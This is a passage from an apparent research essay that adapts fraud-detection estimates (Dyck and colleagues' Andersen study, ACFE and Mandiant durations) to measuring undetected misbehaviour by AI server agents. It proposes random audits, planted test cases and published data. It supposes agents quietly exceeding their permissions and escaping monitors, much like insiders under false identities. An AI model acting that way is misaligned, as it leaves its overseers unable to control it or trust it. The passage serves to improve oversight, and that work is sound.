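For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 1% of the other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, normal scrutiny would be finding a third of the fraud. Estimates of this share ranged from 29% for fraud that auditors detected to 52% for cases where the US Securities and Exchange Commission took action. The best estimate was 33%, with a 95% range of 24% to 45%. From this, Dyck and colleagues estimated that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. These are alleged frauds, because companies settle such cases before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

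Dyck and colleagues tested the objection that Andersen's clients might have been more dishonest to begin with. They found no sign of this in eight measures of fraud from before the scandal. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, and found no significant difference between the groups.

The assumption that investigators exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients is harder to believe. If they exposed only 80%, the normal detection probability would be about 0.26 instead of 0.33. The published figure is therefore more likely to overstate detection than understate it.

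### How long fraud and intrusions last

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds that people commit against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases. Tips were the most common way frauds were detected, followed by internal audits (15%) and reviews by managers (13%). The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

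| How the fraud came to light | Typical duration before detection |
|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 months |
| Reconciling accounts | 8 months |
| A tip, an internal audit or an accident | 12 months |
| An external audit | 18 months |
| Notification by the police | 24 months |

The table suggests that active searching finds fraud sooner, but part of the difference could be because automated monitoring mostly catches simple schemes that would never have lasted two years. ACFE, unlike Dyck and colleagues, has no estimate of how many frauds its members never found.

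Mandiant's overall median for network intrusions was 14 days, but the median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Like an agent, these workers have access that their employer gave them, so there is no break-in to set off an alarm. Criminals who demand a ransom have to announce themselves, but an agent that quietly exceeded its permissions would probably be more like the IT workers.

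### What carries over to agents

These numbers don't apply to AI agents. A 33% probability of detecting fraud at large public companies around 2001 is no evidence that people notice a third of agents' misbehaviour in 2026. Fraudsters usually want money and leave financial traces, while an agent that widens its permissions to restart a program doesn't steal any money. Tips from coworkers would probably be rarer too.

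The method used by Dyck and colleagues can be applied to AI agents, and companies would not have to wait for a scandal to use it. A company could randomly choose 1,000 of its 10,000 server agents and have auditors examine everything those agents did last month, while the rest receive the usual checks. If the auditors find misbehaviour by 30 of the 1,000 (3%) and the usual checks find it in 90 of the other 9,000 (1%), the usual checks detect at most about a third of it. Random selection would also answer the objection about Andersen's clients, since the two groups should differ only by chance.

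Agents are in some ways easier to study than employees, because their logs can cover nearly every action and researchers can give the same task to a thousand copies of a model. But the copies may all make the same mistake, so 1,000 cases from one model are less informative than 1,000 cases involving unrelated people. Models also change quickly. Dyck and colleagues could count frauds that took two years to surface, but a company may replace its agent several times in that period. A detection probability estimated for the old model may not hold for the new one.

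### What a deployer would have to publish

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sorts estimates of AI harm into three tiers. Estimates in the top tier come directly from an authoritative source, such as a register of vehicle crashes. Those in the middle tier combine several partial sources. In the lowest tier, experts can only suggest a plausible range, and sometimes the evidence doesn't support even a guess to the nearest power of ten. Public estimates of quiet misbehaviour by server agents probably belong in the lowest tier today, and deployers would need to publish more data to move them up.

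| Data | What researchers could do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of agent tasks for each kind of work, with the share that ran unattended | Turn counts into rates and correct for shifts between kinds of work |
| Confirmed cases for each kind of work, with the dates of the misbehaviour and its discovery | Measure detection lag and correct for reporting delay |
| Every route by which each case came to light | Compare lists and estimate what they all missed |
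| Number and kinds of planted cases, with the share that staff and monitors noticed | Estimate detection probability |
| Size of random audits, how auditors chose the tasks, what they found and how accurate they were on known cases | Estimate the total rate of misbehaviour |
| Share of agents without central logs, and how long the company keeps the logs | Judge what the other figures leave out |
| Model versions and the company's definition of misbehaviour | Compare companies and years |

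Companies could easily forget to record every way a case was detected. If staff close a case as soon as the monitor flags it, without noting that an employee had also reported it, the two lists will appear to overlap less than they do, and the two-list estimate will be too high.

Publishing exactly which planted cases went unnoticed could help attackers, and perhaps agents trained on the published text. A company could give those details to an independent auditor and publish only the detection probability for each broad kind of case. The auditor should also choose and plant the cases, because a company that designs its own test has an incentive to make it easy.
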